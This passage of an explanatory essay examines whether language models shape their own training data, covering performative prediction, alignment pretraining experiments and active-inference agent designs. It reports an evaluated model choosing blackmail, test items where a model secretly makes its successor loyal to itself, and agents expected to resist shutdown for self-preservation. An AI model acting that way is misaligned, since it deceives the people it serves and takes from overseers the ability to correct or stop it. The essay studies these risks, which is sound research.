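Retraining on new text comes closest to the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But each training step treats the text as fixed and adjusts the model only to move its predictions towards that text. Ordinary language model training therefore has no counterpart to do/da, the factor that lets a free energy agent reduce error by acting.

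### Predictions that people repeat

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum post that presents mostly Kulveit's ideas, suggests how training could favour influential models that have no goals. Suppose some computation inside a model produces a very good explanation of a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on those texts, the same computation helps predict them, so training strengthens that computation. The post labels its predictions about a tighter feedback loop of this kind as speculative.

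For example, suppose there are two ways of explaining the formula, A and B, and people writing unaided use them equally often. The first model learns to do the same, but readers who see A in its answers are twice as likely to repeat it as readers who see B are to repeat B. If half the training text for each new model comes from people writing unaided and half from repeated answers, the share of A rises to 0.583 in the second model and 0.618 in the third, and eventually settles at 0.64.

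The text changes even though each model matches its own training text and none has a goal. Readers' tastes drive the change, moving the text away from what the first model predicted, which was A 50% of the time. The mechanism favours whatever people repeat, which isn't necessarily what makes the text easier to predict.

A model would pull the text towards its own predictions if those predictions were prevented from adjusting to the text. Kulveit told Filan that models trained only to predict text have no equivalent of fixed priors, but that later training may partly provide one by fixing what a helpful assistant would write. If developers trained every model to use explanation A 90 per cent of the time, and readers repeated both explanations equally, A's share of the text would rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Filan doubted that such training goes deep, since people could undo the safety training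 of very large models for under a hundred dollars.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Machine learning researchers use the term performative prediction for predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model and releasing it changes the data.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes a probability, p, that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers take the figure into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability of a run becomes

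p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 causes the event to have exactly that probability. The table shows the average loss for these forecasts and one other, using the same logarithmic loss as language models.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.252 |

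A forecast of about 0.97 gives the lowest possible loss. A forecaster that chose its forecasts to minimise its loss would therefore cause a run on a bank that could have been fairly safe, and would still overstate the danger.

Retraining gives a different result, which depends on the starting forecast. If the model starts at 0.5, runs are slightly rarer than it predicted, so retraining lowers the forecast. That makes runs rarer still, and the forecast eventually settles at 0.1. If the model starts at 0.7, the forecast climbs to 0.9 in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several forms of repeated training lead to forecasts that are self-fulfilling, or close to it. These forecasts can be harmful, and retraining doesn't search for the one with the lowest loss. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that help to produce their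 own training data, and treats the point where retraining changes nothing as a sensible target.

### When selection rewards influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when a learning program begins to exploit its own effect on the data. The program had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Guessing that high added at least 0.25 to the squared error but removed all the later error on the other number.

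Under ordinary gradient training, programs did not exploit this opportunity. That could change when Krueger and colleagues trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to guess high got easier data and better scores, so the procedure copied them and guessing high became more common, even though the loss function stayed the same. In a simulated news service, recommendation programs trained with this procedure shifted their users' interests earlier and further than those trained without it.

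Selection of this kind could reward a language model for changing the world only if developers compared models by how well each one predicts text it has influenced. If all the candidates are tested on the same text, none of them gains an advantage from its own influence. Developers also produce only a few generations of models a year, which would limit the effect of selection. It is still a conjecture that this happens to language models at all.

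### Do models become what people write about them?

Text about AI provides a more direct test of self-fulfilling predictions. A model trained on many stories about deceptive AI may predict deception when it continues a text as an AI assistant. The assistant would then behave deceptively, because the model's predictions determine what the assistant does.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models whose training text differed in what it contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For two of them, about 1 per cent of the text was model-written documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. The models then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a good and a bad action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal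 to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the documents about bad behaviour only moved the model from just below chance to chance. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which lasted through further training as an assistant. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about bad behaviour now also did better than the one trained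 on ordinary text, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy would have made it do worse.

The effect seems to fade in stronger models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a March 2026 experiment on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third copy on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the earlier study. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, including impossible coding problems that could lead a model to cheat, the choice of documents made no consistent difference.

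For agents, then, training on outcomes may matter more than the descriptions of AI in their training text. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* also gives more weight to later training, in reply to critics who say that publishing scenarios of AI disaster could help cause such a disaster.

Both experiments test only the half of the loop in which text changes the model, since researchers decided which documents to add. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (Cadei and Internò, 2025) looked for signs of the whole loop in 31 models released up to 2025. It combined the models' results on personality questionnaires into a score between 0 and 1 for socially desirable answers. The score rose by 0.047 a year, or nearly a quarter of the scale in five years.

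Cadei and Internò suggest that the models are learning from text increasingly full of people's conversations with earlier, agreeable models. But developers also train models directly to give answers that people like, which could produce the same trend without any feedback loop. Cadei and Internò accept that undisclosed differences between the models may confound the result. A better test would be to train identical models on text from before and after chatbots became common, and give them the questionnaires before any training as assistants.

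### Do models know themselves better?

Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that a tighter loop would improve a model's knowledge of itself. They compare a model that only reads to someone who watches dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure on the screens is them without waving a hand to check.

A model can also learn about itself from its training text, but less reliably. Kulveit told Filan that models from companies other than OpenAI often called themselves ChatGPT, as one would expect if that was the most likely name for a chatbot in their training text.

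Researchers have since tested models' self-knowledge directly, with conflicting results. *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, reports that a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. It also reports that when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, the model's predictions changed to match.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found much less self-knowledge across nine tests of behaviour, such as whether a model gives in to pushback or misuses a tool. The correlation between models' predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The most advanced models showed no clear advantage in knowledge specific to themselves.

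These results count against the prediction, because models now get much more feedback on their actions than they did in 2023. The results aren't decisive, since a model might learn to recognise the effects of its own actions without being able to describe its character. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning on interactive tasks would be more informative.

### Are a model's goals just predictions?

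*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* goes further and argues that language models have no utility function, only predictions. It defines a goal as something the agent expects to happen and that depends on the agent's own actions. Its main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the model's reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation, it still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. In one case involving blackmail, it wrote, "This perfectly fits the scenario." According to the post, the model was completing a story in the most coherent way.

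That is a plausible reading of the blackmail case, though a model with stable preferences might also misbehave in a test because it had concluded that nobody would get hurt. The definition of a goal is less convincing, because it implies that anyone who expects to drink too much has that as a goal, even if they don't want to. The post acknowledges that it has no full mathematical model yet, and that its definition doesn't cover long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

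### Preferences that people can read

Active inference may be more useful as a design for AI systems than as a description of existing ones. Agents that plan using active inference can store preferred outcomes separately from beliefs, so a person could in principle inspect and change the preferences without altering the beliefs.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing the matrices for likelihoods, transitions and preferences with plain-language sentences produced by a language model. Agents would form a hierarchy and pass preferences down it, with human values at the top. *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) recommends active inference for agents that learn from their own experience, so that people need not keep designing rewards. People would still have to specify the preferences, which is much like designing rewards.

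Readable preferences make an agent safer only if they determine its actions. A language model could write that it welcomes correction while its weights lead it to do something else. Wen sees this danger in a rival method, where models may learn to produce safe-sounding answers unconnected to their behaviour. Wen also concedes that natural language may be less transparent than the proposal assumes.

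Wen also suggests that minimising surprise makes agents responsive to correction, but that depends on what they prefer. If an agent's preferences give a probability of 0.99 to finishing its task and 0.01 to a shutdown, a plan that allows the shutdown has an expected free energy of 4.605, and a plan that prevents it has 0.010. Wen expects such agents to develop strategies for self-preservation, and relies on readable preferences and records to keep them in check. None of this has been tested yet. Wen proposes a test on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, with added measures of how agents respond to correction and whether their preferences drift.

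Philip Wilson and colleagues ran a simulation for *Active inference* (2026), which proposes describing the agency of AI systems by their beliefs, preferences and empowerment. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it observes next. They used a T-shaped maze with a cue, like that of Nuijten and colleagues, but with an electric shock in the arm without food. At the start, left and right offered the same odds, so the agent had only two distinguishable options, or 1 bit of empowerment. After the cue, all three options led to different outcomes, so it had 1.585 bits. If it went left or right first, it was stuck there with 0 bits.

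Wilson and colleagues conclude that physical barriers can control systems with no empowerment, while highly empowered ones have to be influenced through their preferences. But the same agent's empowerment was 0 or 1.585 depending on where it had gone, so the measure reflects an agent's situation at least as much as the agent. They also wrote the maze agent's preferences into its model. To use the method on a language model, someone would first have to find which of its billions of weights encode preferences.
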